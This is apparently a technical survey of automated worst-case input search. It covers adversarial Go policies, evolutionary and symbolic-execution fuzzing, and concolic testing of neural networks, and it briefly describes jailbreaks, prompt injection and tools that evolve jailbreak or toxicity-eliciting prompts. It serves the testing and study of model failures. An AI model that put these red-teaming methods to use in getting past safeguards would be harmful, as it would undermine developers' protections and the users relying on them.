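# Automated search for a model's most harmful inputs: symbolic seeding and evolutionary methods

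## The search for a model's worst inputs

Automated worst-case search uses an algorithm to look for the inputs on which a machine learning model behaves worst. The algorithm proposes an input, runs the model on it, scores how bad the response is, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The idea comes from software testing, and researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, robot controllers and language models. Ordinary testing measures a model's average performance, which can be excellent even if the model fails completely on rare inputs.

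KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by steering the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of stones that a competent human would save. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and presumably such positions came up too rarely in those games for training to correct the mistake. A rating computed from ordinary games does not reveal the flaw, since it is superhuman either way.

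If a model fails with probability p on a random input, the failure lowers its average success rate by p, and n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stay on their feet. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, a success rate above 99.999%. Running 300,000 random episodes, more than the training took, would still leave about a 6% chance of never seeing a fall. A search that concentrated on difficult starting postures needed 33 episodes to find one in the median case.

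The same problem arises with language models at a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and then misbehave somewhere among billions of requests. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated rates of misbehaviour before release by replaying real users' conversations with the new model writing the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

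Searching does not replace this kind of measurement. Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast changes in how often a misbehaviour occurs, using prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. Where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from these hand-picked prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. Inputs selected for being bad are evidence of how severe misbehaviour can get, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

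### The problem in symbols

Write f for the model, x for an input and f(x) for the model's response. A harm score h turns the response into a number, higher meaning worse. X is the set of inputs the searcher may use, and B is the budget, the number of times the searcher may query the model. The task is then

$$\text{maximise } h(f(x)) \text{ over } x \in X, \text{ with at most } B \text{ queries to } f.$$

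The input that attains the maximum is the worst-case input. The harm score also goes by the names "objective" and, in evolutionary work, "fitness".

Choosing X, the set of allowed inputs, takes a lot of judgement. Without limits on x, the problem is often trivial or pointless. Wang and colleagues make this argument against another group's attack on KataGo, developed at about the same time, which added adversarially chosen moves to the board. They argue that an attacker who can dictate KataGo's moves might as well make it resign. Their own program could only place stones or pass, like any player, so a real opponent could exploit the weaknesses it found. For an image classifier, X might contain only pictures that differ imperceptibly from a given photograph. For a language model, it might contain whole prompts, or only endings that the searcher attaches to a fixed request. Enlarging X can raise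 the maximum harm score but never lower it, so scores from two searches are comparable only if both used the same limits.

X is also far too large to exhaust. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states. A text of just twenty tokens (the word fragments that language models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, allows about 10⁹⁴ combinations. Any real search tries a vanishing fraction of them, say x₁ to x_B, and reports the best score among those:

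$$\max_{i \le B} h(f(x_i)) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} h(f(x)).$$

The left side is what the search found and the right side is the truth, so the result is a lower bound on how bad the model is. Wang and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is, and their next search supports this. Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. They blocked that trick with a hard-coded rule and searched again, and the second search found the ring-shaped captures, an unrelated flaw. KataGo's developer later added such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the ring attack still won 65% of games against a KataGo version from December 2023 and, with KataGo searching much harder before each move, 56% against one from May 2024. Those rates are lower than the original one, so the retraining probably helped, but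 it did not remove the flaw. How much confidence to place in a model after a search finds nothing is a separate statistical question.

When a model's responses are partly random, as those of language models usually are, the same x can score high on one run and low on the next. The quantity worth maximising is then the expected score, or the probability of failure, which is how Uesato and colleagues set up the problem. The bound above holds only for expected scores in this case. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the expected score of the input that got it, so a careful searcher runs that input again before reporting a number.

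*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on generative models, divides automated attacks into the same parts: a space of candidates, a goal, and an operation that moves from one candidate to the next. The goal has to guide that operation. *Search-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, explains that testers can steer the search if they can estimate which of several inputs is closer to the one they want. A score that is 1 for failure and 0 for everything else provides no such estimate until the search finds its first failure. This was the main obstacle for Uesato and colleagues, whose humanoids either fell or did not. The choice of h therefore matters a great deal, and a bad choice can direct the search toward the wrong inputs.

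### Access, and some vocabulary

The choice of search method depends on the searcher's access to the model. With black-box access, the searcher sees only outputs, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. With white-box access, it also sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the score. Wang and colleagues had what they call grey-box access: they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. Evolutionary search needs only the scores, which is mainly why people use it on models whose weights they cannot see. A searcher with no access to the target can still develop an attack on a different model, and that attack may also work on the target. The KataGo attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

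Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found that companies used the word for exercises with very different goals, participants and standards of disclosure, and they warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Automated search is one of several red-teaming methods, and it has a stated objective and budget.

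A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants text in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's instructions. Researchers can study prompt injection with harmless targets. In one set of tests in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. One of the attacker's goals was to make the model answer 42 regardless of the problem, and it is easy to check whether such an attack succeeded.

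Researchers usually report an attack success rate for both jailbreaks and injections, which is the share of goals or attempts that a judge, either a model or a rule, counts as successful. Lin and colleagues note that some studies check for stock refusal phrases while others use a second language model as the judge, so two success rates may not measure the same thing.

### One generation of evolutionary search

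Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, varies them, and keeps those with the highest scores. For example, suppose a small model adds pairs of five-digit numbers correctly, except that it drops any carry into a column whose two digits sum to 9. The search has only the model's answers and no information about the flaw, and the harm score is the size of the error.

The search starts from four pairs drawn at random, A to D in the table below. The model answers C and D correctly, so both score 0, although D involves a carry. The search then selects the two highest-scoring pairs, A and B, as parents.

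Crossover combines parents A and B. Child E takes the first three digits of each number from A and the last two from B. E keeps both parents' errors and scores 1,010. Mutation makes a small random change to one parent. Child F is A with only the second digit of its first number changed. That digit helped cause A's error, so the error disappears.

| Pair | Origin | Sum | Model's answer | Correct answer | Harm score |
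|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 24731 + 35824 | 59555 | 60555 | 1,000 |
| B | random | 61246 + 12158 | 73394 | 73404 | 10 |
| C | random | 30512 + 41263 | 71775 | 71775 | 0 |
| D | random | 15067 + 22318 | 37385 | 37385 | 0 |
| E | crossover of A and B | 24746 + 35858 | 59594 | 60604 | 1,010 |
| F | mutation of A | 26731 + 35824 | 62555 | 62555 | 0 |

Rescoring the children takes two queries, which brings the total to six. The best four of the six pairs (E, A, B and one that scored 0) form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

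E scores 1,010, but the largest error this model can make is 10,100, ten times as large. No change to a single digit of E improves its score, so a search that made only such changes and accepted only improvements would stop there. Changing two digits at once can improve it. For example, 65746 + 35858 scores 10,010. Populations, crossover and occasional larger mutations exist largely to help a search continue past points like E, though nothing guarantees that they will. This toy problem is also easier than real ones. About one random pair in 500 produces the maximum error, so blind sampling would work well here, but it would not work for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

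*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses the same loop to evolve prompts that lead language models to produce toxic text, with only black-box access to the models. A moderation system supplies the score. Mutations include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating a prompt into another language and back. Two crossover operators merge the meaning of two prompts. Some operators performed considerably better than others.

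### Three kinds of symbolic seed

The toy search started from random pairs. The choice of starting points, called seeds, can matter more than the search itself. Some evidence comes from a harmless field, the design of rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) concludes that evolution, with a language model making the mutations, refines the programs it starts from but does not discover very different kinds of program unaided. It recommends picking seeds that already score well. These findings cover one engineering problem and may not carry over to attacks.

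"Symbolic seeding" means producing seeds by reasoning over explicit structure instead of drawing them at random. The term is a description rather than an established name, and it covers at least three practices that otherwise have little in common.

One method is to solve for the input. Suppose a program misbehaves only if 3a + b = 77 and b is greater than 50, where a and b are integers between 0 and 999. Nine of the million possible inputs qualify. Random testing will probably take tens of thousands of attempts to find one, but a constraint solver can compute a solution, such as a = 5 and b = 62, directly from the two conditions. Symbolic execution collects such conditions automatically by running the program on unknowns instead of specific values. Given the carry rule of the flawed adder, a solver could find a pair such as 65471 + 35582, which has the maximum error of 10,100, without querying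 the model. Unlike the evolutionary search, this method requires knowing the rule.

Another method is to assemble inputs from a grammar, a set of rules for building well-formed inputs, or from parts whose types determine how they fit together. A grammar keeps the search from wasting queries on gibberish that the target would reject. *Evolutionary Grammar-Based Fuzzing* (2020) combines a grammar whose rules have probabilities with an evolutionary algorithm to trigger defects in ordinary software. Saletta and Ferretti apply a grammar-based evolutionary search to prompts in *Exploring the Prompt Space of Large Language Models through Evolutionary Sampling*.

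The most recent practice is to start from a library of attack programs. *RedDarwin* (2026) evolves a population of executable procedures derived from known jailbreak methods, modifying and recombining them. Each procedure is a way of producing prompts, so a successful one can be reused on new goals. *h4rm3l* (2024) falls between a grammar and a library. It defines a small programming language whose programs chain together text transformations from a library that users can extend, and each transformation has adjustable settings.

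The evidence for each kind of seed is different. A solved input is derived from conditions on the program, and it will do what the solver predicts if those conditions describe the program correctly. A grammar guarantees only that its inputs are well formed, so the search has to test whether any of them does harm. An attack program has worked against particular models, most of them older than the one under test. Good results from constraint solving on ordinary software are therefore no reason to expect good results from a library of jailbreak programs, or the reverse, and each method needs its own experiments.

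## Symbolic execution and evolutionary search in ordinary software

Software testers were combining constraint solving with evolutionary search by the mid-2010s, before large language models existed. They also measured how much each technique adds to the other.

### Solving for a path

The previous section used a program that misbehaves only if 3a + b = 77 and b is greater than 50. As code, it might look like this:

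```
t = 3*a + b
if t == 77:
    if b > 50:
        crash()
```

Symbolic execution runs this code with unknowns α and β in place of a and b. After the first line, t holds the expression 3α + β. At the first "if", that expression may or may not equal 77, so the executor splits into two copies, one for each case, and each copy records its condition. The copy in which the expression equals 77 reaches the second "if" and splits again. The program therefore has three paths, each with its own list of conditions.

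| Path | Conditions | One solution |
|---|---|---|
| First test fails | 3α + β ≠ 77 | a = 0, b = 0 |
| First test passes, second fails | 3α + β = 77 and β ≤ 50 | a = 20, b = 17 |
| Both tests pass | 3α + β = 77 and β > 50 | a = 5, b = 62 |

A constraint solver takes one such list and either returns values that satisfy it or shows that none exist. The last row corresponds to the crash.

Concolic testing reaches the same input by starting from a real run. With a = 1 and b = 2, t is 5 and the first test fails. The tester reverses that condition and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies it, a = 20 and b = 17. Those values pass the first test and fail the second. The tester then reverses the second condition while keeping the first, and the solver returns a = 5 and b = 62, which crashes the program. The search took three runs and two calls to the solver.

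Symbolic execution struggles with larger programs because every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, a problem known as path explosion. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that reads 100 characters and fails if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. The executor splits at every character, which leads to as many as 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Each path is also slow to explore, since the executor interprets the program instead of running it directly, and solving the conditions can take a long time. *Improving Function Coverage with Munch* (2017) notes that a symbolic executor may therefore get stuck in the shallow parts of a program and never reach the deeper branches.

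### Mutating inputs that already ran

Fuzzing means running a program on many inputs and watching for crashes. A mutation-based fuzzer such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) applies the evolutionary loop from the previous section to files, starting with one or more seed files.

Bugs are too rare to guide a fuzzer's search by themselves, so most fuzzers try to maximise the amount of code they have exercised, as She, Pei and colleagues explain in *NEUZZ* (2018). AFL records each jump from one block of code to another and adds an input to the population if it causes a new jump. It also counts how often loops run, in groups that double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). According to *NEUZZ*, fuzzers mostly use evolution rather than gradients because a program's behaviour changes abruptly at its branches, which leaves no smooth slope to follow.

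AFL handles the 25 Bs well. The positions of the Bs don't affect its loop counts, so it can make progress by keeping inputs with more of them, without considering the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. It struggles with exact conditions. If a program compares a 32-bit number with one particular value, every wrong number takes the same path, so AFL gets no feedback that a guess is close. It has to try numbers at random, with a chance of 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion, each time.

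### Both techniques on one program

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number followed by eight small items. If the number is wrong, the program stops. Otherwise, it sorts the items by insertion sort, which takes them from left to right and moves each one left past any larger items. The harm score is the number of comparisons between items. Items that are already sorted score 7, because each item after the first needs one comparison. Items in reverse order score 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28, because each item has to pass all those before it.

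At a thousand runs a second, a fuzzer working alone would need about 50 days on average to get past the number. A symbolic executor gets past it with a single call to the solver, but then has to explore one path for every ordering of the items. Eight items have 40,320 orderings, which is manageable, but 64 items have about 10⁸⁹.

The sensible approach is to use the solver for the number and evolution for the items. The table shows some inputs that such a search might pass through, each starting with the correct number.

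| Items | Origin | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | seed | 7 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 0 | last item mutated | 13 |
| 9 2 3 4 5 6 7 0 | first item mutated | 18 |
| 8 7 6 5 1 2 3 4 | later generation | 25 |
| 5 6 7 8 4 3 2 1 | later generation | 25 |
| 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | crossover of the two above | 28 |

The final step takes the first half of one parent and the second half of the other.

With only eight items, most of the reduction in search comes from the solver. Of the 40,320 orderings, 128 reach the maximum of 28, including reverse order, so once the solver has supplied the number, blind sampling would find one in about 315 tries, compared with over a trillion without it. Evolution becomes necessary for longer lists. With 64 items, roughly one ordering in 10⁷⁰ reaches the maximum, but an evolutionary search can still make progress towards it because moving a single item often raises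 the score a little.

### Hybrids that look for crashes

The simplest hybrid, symbolic seeding in the most literal sense, uses the solver once, at the start. In KleeFL, the symbolic executor KLEE produces inputs that pass a program's checks, and a fuzzer takes them as seeds. *Feeding the Fuzzers with KLEE* (Zmysłowski, 2018) describes a similar pairing of KLEE with AFL at Samsung's research institute in Poland. *DeepFuzzer* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues) also uses lightweight symbolic execution to make initial seeds that get the fuzzer past complicated checks. The weakness of this design is that a program may have further checks deep inside that the solver did not reach before fuzzing began.

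Driller, built by Stephens and colleagues, calls the solver when the fuzzer, AFL, has tried a set number of mutations without finding a new jump. Driller then symbolically traces each input that AFL marked as interesting. It holds every byte at its actual value, so each trace follows only one path and the number of paths cannot explode. At each branch, Driller checks whether the other side would lead to a jump that AFL has not reached. If so, it briefly lifts the restriction on the bytes, solves for an input that takes the other side, and passes that input to AFL.

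Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, with up to 24 hours for each program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, as many as the contest's top-scoring team. Driller's 77 included six that neither technique had crashed on its own.

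That is a fairly modest gain over AFL, and Driller also had a pool of 64 extra processor cores for its symbolic part. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced useful new inputs for only 13 of those, but it helped a lot there. In those 13 programs, AFL's first attempt had found 28% of all the jumps eventually found. The solver's 101 inputs added 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating them.

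One program in the set simulated the testing of electrical circuits. It accepted commands only as specific 32-bit numbers, then required further exact values for the circuit's components. Driller needed three calls to the solver, with fuzzing in between, and found the crash after about two and a quarter hours. A hybrid that used the solver only at the start might well have failed to get past one of the later checks.

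Driller does badly when a check depends on the whole input. Stephens and colleagues describe a program that verifies a hash, a number computed from the rest of the input. The solver can produce an input with a matching hash, but almost any mutation then breaks the match, so the fuzzer is useless and the solver has to do all the exploration. In the sorting example, the number being checked is independent of the items, so a mutation ruins an input only if it changes that number.

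### Hybrids that look for slow inputs

Running time is more like a harm score than a crash is, because it varies by degree. An attacker can tie up a server by sending it an input that takes unusually long to process. *Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) combines symbolic execution with evolutionary search to find such inputs in Java programs.

Badger runs a fuzzer and a symbolic executor side by side, and each regularly imports the other's best inputs. The fuzzer keeps an input if it reaches new code or uses more resources than any earlier input. The symbolic executor arranges all the paths seen so far in a tree and labels each branching point with the average resource use of the paths below it. It extends the tree first at points that may lead to new code, then at points with the highest average. If the program being tested sorts three numbers, for example, the executor might choose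 a point where the first number is no larger than the second and add the condition that the second is larger than the third. The constraint solver then returns 1, 1, 0, which takes more resources to sort than the input Badger started with.

If the quantity Badger is maximizing depends on the input's values as well as its path, Badger uses the solver to find the values that make that quantity largest on that path. Suppose the quantity is the sum of two positive inputs, each at most 100. The solver returns 100 and 100 directly, while a fuzzer would have to approach those values gradually.

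Noller and colleagues compared Badger with its two halves and with Kelinci, the ordinary coverage-seeking fuzzer they had based it on. All started from a meaningless file and ran for five hours. The table gives average final costs for four of the programs, in units that differ from row to row.

| Program | Starting input | Symbolic only | Fuzzer seeking coverage | Fuzzer seeking coverage and cost | Badger |
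|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort, 64 items | 509 | 3,025 | 6,701 | 9,533 | 9,850 |
| Quicksort, 64 items | 2,829 | 2,970 | 3,161 | 3,719 | 3,683 |
| File compression | 1,505,039 | 1,509,880 | 1,775,438 | 1,779,457 | 1,800,831 |
| Smart contract | 3 | 1,000,107 | 1,000,107 | 11,934,664 | 16,218,905 |

In three of the four programs, all except file compression, rewarding the fuzzer for making the program do more work had a bigger effect than adding the solver. On insertion sort, the change of objective raised the result by 2,832 and the solver added another 317. On quicksort, the solver made no real difference. On a hash table, the fuzzer alone did slightly better than Badger, but the fuzzer's best run found 39 of a possible 63 collisions, well short of the true worst case.

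Badger's clearer advantage was speed. On insertion sort, it took 61 minutes to match the result that the cost-seeking fuzzer reached in 219 minutes. Noller and colleagues acknowledge that Badger used two processes to the fuzzer's one, but doubling the computing power would at best roughly halve the time, and Badger cut it by more than two thirds.

### Evolving the path instead of the input

Badger evolves inputs, whereas *PathFuzzing* (Chen and Wang, 2025) evolves paths and uses the solver to find inputs that follow them. Each path is a string of bits, one for each decision at a branch. In the sorting example, 1 means "the item on the left is larger, so keep moving" and 0 means "stop here". The sorted list is then 0000000 and the reversed list is a string of twenty-eight 1s. Every comparison uses one bit, so the program runs longer when it consumes a longer string.

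PathFuzzing scores a bit string by running the program symbolically and using the string to choose which branches to take. It adds up the resources used along the path, and a solver checks that some real input could follow that path. Mutation flips one bit and sometimes also randomises all the bits after it. Crossover replaces the end or a middle section of one string with a piece of another, or inserts a piece. Each generation keeps the best string from the previous one, and selection partly favours strings whose beginnings differ from the others'. When the search ends, the solver turns the best string into an actual input.

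This encoding helps because inputs that follow the same path usually take the same amount of computation, so the search no longer wastes runs distinguishing between them. It also makes some worst cases very simple, such as a string of all 1s for a basic quicksort that always splits the list around its first item. A search can find that more 1s mean more computation, and crossover can combine pieces that contain many 1s.

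But many strings describe paths that no input can follow. Chen and Wang show how fragile the basic version is by changing their quicksort so that it also compares the first item with itself. The program behaves as before, but each added comparison has only one possible outcome. For a list of N items, just 1 string in 2²ᴺ⁻² is now valid. To fix this, they check whether both sides of each branch are possible as the program runs. If one side is impossible, the program takes the other without using up a bit, so every string corresponds to a real path. This requires a call to the solver at each branch that depends on the input, except where the tester knows in advance that both sides are always possible.

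Chen and Wang compared PathFuzzing with a purely evolutionary fuzzer and a purely symbolic search on 19 programs, for up to two hours per run. PathFuzzing found inputs that used more resources than the fuzzer's on 13 programs, than the symbolic search's on 17, and than both on 12. The benefit was largest on basic quicksort with 128 items, where PathFuzzing reached a resource use of 8,255, the maximum possible (128 + 127 + … + 2), while the fuzzer reached 4,842 and the symbolic search 954. But the fuzzer did better on the more elaborate quicksort from Java's standard library, by 1,262 to 1,018, and on insertion sort with 128 items, by 7,945 to 7,356. PathFuzzing may have fallen behind on insertion sort because the strings are thousands of bits long and slow to evaluate.

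These results are encouraging but preliminary. The largest programs had about 100 lines. Chen and Wang wrote both baselines themselves, modelling them on Badger's two halves, and did not run Badger itself. They also manually set the string length and marked the branches where PathFuzzing could skip the solver.

### Conditions for success

All of these hybrids need code that specifies exactly what an input must satisfy to take each branch, in a form a solver can process. That is not always enough, since Driller's solver did not help on 28 of the 41 programs where AFL was stuck. A neural network stores most of what it has learned in numerical weights rather than in explicit tests, so concolic testing of networks has to treat something else as a branch.

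Evolutionary search also needs fast runs because it discards most of the candidates it tries. This is practical when a run takes a fraction of a millisecond or so. Driller leaves as much work as it can to the fuzzer for this reason. Chen and Wang found that PathFuzzing did best on small programs with large inputs, which they attribute to the evolutionary algorithm's need to evaluate many candidates quickly. A query to a large language model can take seconds and usually costs money, so the same budget allows far fewer generations of candidates.

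The scoring must also be unambiguous, so that the same input always gets the same score and a higher score means a worse result. Noller and colleagues counted the jumps a program makes instead of timing it with a clock, because other activity on the machine distorts clock times. Stephens and colleagues fixed the random numbers their test programs used, so that an input would behave the same way on every run, and replayed each crash to confirm it. A language model's randomness can often be fixed too, but whether a response is harmful remains a matter of judgement.

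## Symbolic analysis of neural networks, from 2018

Concolic testing works by reversing branches. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, but it can branch in the activation function, which each artificial neuron, or unit, applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most popular activation function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is an "if" statement, with a branch that a tester can reverse.

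A ReLU unit is on if its sum is positive and off if not. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear function of its input. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of linear functions, one for each on/off pattern that some input can produce. Each pattern corresponds to a path through a program.

### A network with two units

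Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Suppose y should never be negative, so the harm score is −y. At (0.6, 0.2), the first unit is on with a value of 0.4, and the second is off because 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 is negative. So y is 0.4. The network has four on/off patterns.

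| First unit | Second unit | Conditions | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 3x₂ |

A concolic tester that has just run (0.6, 0.2) can keep the first unit on, require the second to be on as well, and add the condition that y is negative. A solver might then return (0.6, 0.5), a mild failure where y is −0.1. An evolutionary search can start there and mutate the input to make the failure worse. Raising x₂ to 0.8 brings y to −0.8, then raising x₁ to 0.9 brings it to −1.3. Further mutations can reach (1, 1), where y is −2, its lowest possible value. The first unit switches off and on again along the way, but the evolutionary search doesn't need to track this.

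Evolution could also have worked without the solver here, since y falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0.2. The solver would be more useful from a start such as (0.1, 0.3). Both units are off there and y is 0 at every nearby point, so small mutations can't guide the search. A quarter of the input square is flat in this way.

The solver could also have found (1, 1) without evolution. A linear program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, so solving four of them, one per pattern, would find it directly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a billion for 30 units. The tools below differ mostly in how they choose the few patterns they solve.

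### Switching on one unit at a time

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepConcolic in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* and described it as the first concolic tester for neural networks. It tries to build a set of tests with high neuron coverage, meaning that as many hidden units as possible are each activated by at least one test.

DeepConcolic looks for a unit that no test has switched on, and for the existing test that comes closest to switching it on. It writes a linear program that keeps every unit in the earlier layers on or off, as it was for that test, and requires the chosen unit to switch on. The program leaves out later layers because they cannot affect the chosen unit. Many inputs may satisfy these conditions, so the program finds the one nearest to the original test, measured by the largest change to any pixel. DeepConcolic can instead count the changed pixels,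 but that distance isn't linear and needs a different optimiser.

Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic switched on 97.6% of the hidden units in a network that reads handwritten MNIST digits, within a 12-hour limit. DeepXplore, an earlier gradient-based tool, reached 81% to 83% but finished in seconds. About 14% of DeepConcolic's tests were adversarial examples, meaning that the network labeled them differently from the nearest image whose label is known. In the closest of them, no pixel differed from that image by more than one brightness level out of 255.

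Sun and colleagues also searched directly for a worst case, meaning a pair of similar images that produce the most different responses from the network. They scored each pair by dividing the change in the network's response by the change in the image. Around one digit, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. This clearly improved on random sampling, but DeepConcolic used a derivative-free search that repeatedly adjusts one image of the pair, rather than a linear program. The result therefore supports directed search in general more than constraint solving.

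### Changing the label without changing the path

DeepCheck takes the opposite approach and keeps the pattern of on and off units fixed. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*. DeepCheck translates a trained network into ordinary code, with an "if" for each ReLU, and treats one pixel of an image as an unknown x while holding the others at their actual values. Each unit's sum then has the form a + bx, so the condition for keeping that unit on or off is an inequality in x. DeepCheck adds the condition that some other label gets the highest score and passes all the conditions to a solver. A solution gives an image that takes the same path through the network as the original but gets a different label.

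Gopinath and colleagues describe the absence of a solution as a proof of robustness, but the proof covers only one pattern. The same pixel might still change the label through another pattern.

The test network had 784 inputs and four layers of ten units, with about 8,200 parameters (the numbers set by training). The analysis covered ten images, one for each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change its label, and there were 126 such pixels in total. The network was only 92% accurate, which is poor for this task, so the count may not be typical of other networks.

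DeepCheck needed between 71 and 516 attempts to find the first pixel that worked when it started from the top left corner. Ranking the pixels by importance reduced this to at most 21 attempts for every image, and to one attempt for four of them. DeepCheck computed importance by multiplying each pixel's value by its coefficient in the formula for the predicted label. Those coefficients are the gradient of the label's score, so even this symbolic tool relies on gradients to choose which pixels to try first.

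Ranking the pixels also made the number of pairs manageable. Such an image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but the top 5% of pixels form only 741. For seven of the ten images, altering the two highest-ranked pixels was enough to change the label.

Gopinath and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies film reviews of up to 30 words as positive or negative. Text was harder because the network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the numbers the solver returned usually matched no real word. DeepCheck replaced them with the nearest words in the vocabulary and ran the network on the result, and sometimes the label no longer changed. On the 11 texts they report, successful attacks replaced about 7 words on average when DeepCheck chose the words by importance, and about 14 when it chose at random. One attack replaced 17 words, more than half the text, so it is hard to call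 the result the same review.

### Neuron coverage as a search goal

Neuron coverage is modelled on the code coverage that guides fuzzers such as AFL. The fuzzer DeepHunter uses neuron coverage along with four finer measures. One of these, which DeepConcolic also supports, checks whether tests have pushed each unit's value above an upper bound and below a lower one. DeepHunter mutates images by changing pixel values or moving the pixels around, within limits meant to preserve what the picture shows (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024, *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*).

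But a unit can contribute to a failure without changing state. In the two-unit network, the single input (0.9, 0.2) switches on both units, which brings neuron coverage to 100% while y is a harmless 0.5. No other input can raise coverage further, although y can fall to −2. DeepCheck's attacks show the same problem in a trained network. An attack that follows the same path as the original image adds nothing to neuron coverage, so a search that keeps only inputs with new coverage would discard it. Gopinath and colleagues say that earlier testing tools missed these attacks for this reason.

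DeepConcolic's results also suggest a weak connection between coverage and failures. Sun and colleagues ran it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using both distance measures.

| Images | Distance | Neuron coverage | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | largest change to a pixel | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| MNIST | number of changed pixels | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change to a pixel | 85.0% | 0.8% |
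| CIFAR-10 | number of changed pixels | 98.6% | 5.6% |

On MNIST, coverage was nearly the same in both runs, but the share of adversarial tests differed by a factor of 26. The runs allowed different kinds of change, which must explain part of the difference, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing attack algorithms to also increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular labels. This is fairly strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a harm score, but it doesn't rule out every measure of internal activity. Some later tools still measure activity inside the network but weight its units by their influence on the answer.

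### Choosing pixels and branches by influence

PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, tries to change the label directly. Yu and colleagues extended it to several kinds of network, including some without ReLUs. Smooth activation functions have no natural branches, so the researchers added artificial ones, such as a test of whether a unit's sum is at least 3. To choose which pixels to treat as unknowns, they used DeepSHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to the network's answer.

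The attacks on 100 digit images started by changing one pixel and, where that failed, moved up to 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each attempt had a limit of half an hour. On a convolutional network (a common design for images) with 678 parameters, PyCT changed the label of 53% of the images when DeepSHAP chose the pixels and 6% when they were chosen at random. On a similar network with 2,418 parameters, the figures were 73% and 3%.

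The order in which PyCT explored branches also affected its success rate, and the best order depended on the network. On the smallest network, solving the deepest branches first raised the success rate from 53% to 87%. On a recurrent network, which reads an image row by row and carries information forward, the same change lowered it from 62% to 9%.

Yu and colleagues also ran PyCT and DeepConcolic on the same 1,000 images, with a ten-minute limit for each attack. On the smallest network, PyCT succeeded on 71% of the images by changing up to 32 pixels, while DeepConcolic succeeded on 7% although it could change every pixel. DeepConcolic's successes took about 5 seconds each, compared with more than 5 minutes for PyCT. Unlike PyCT, DeepConcolic searched for inputs that switch on units, and it changed labels only incidentally.

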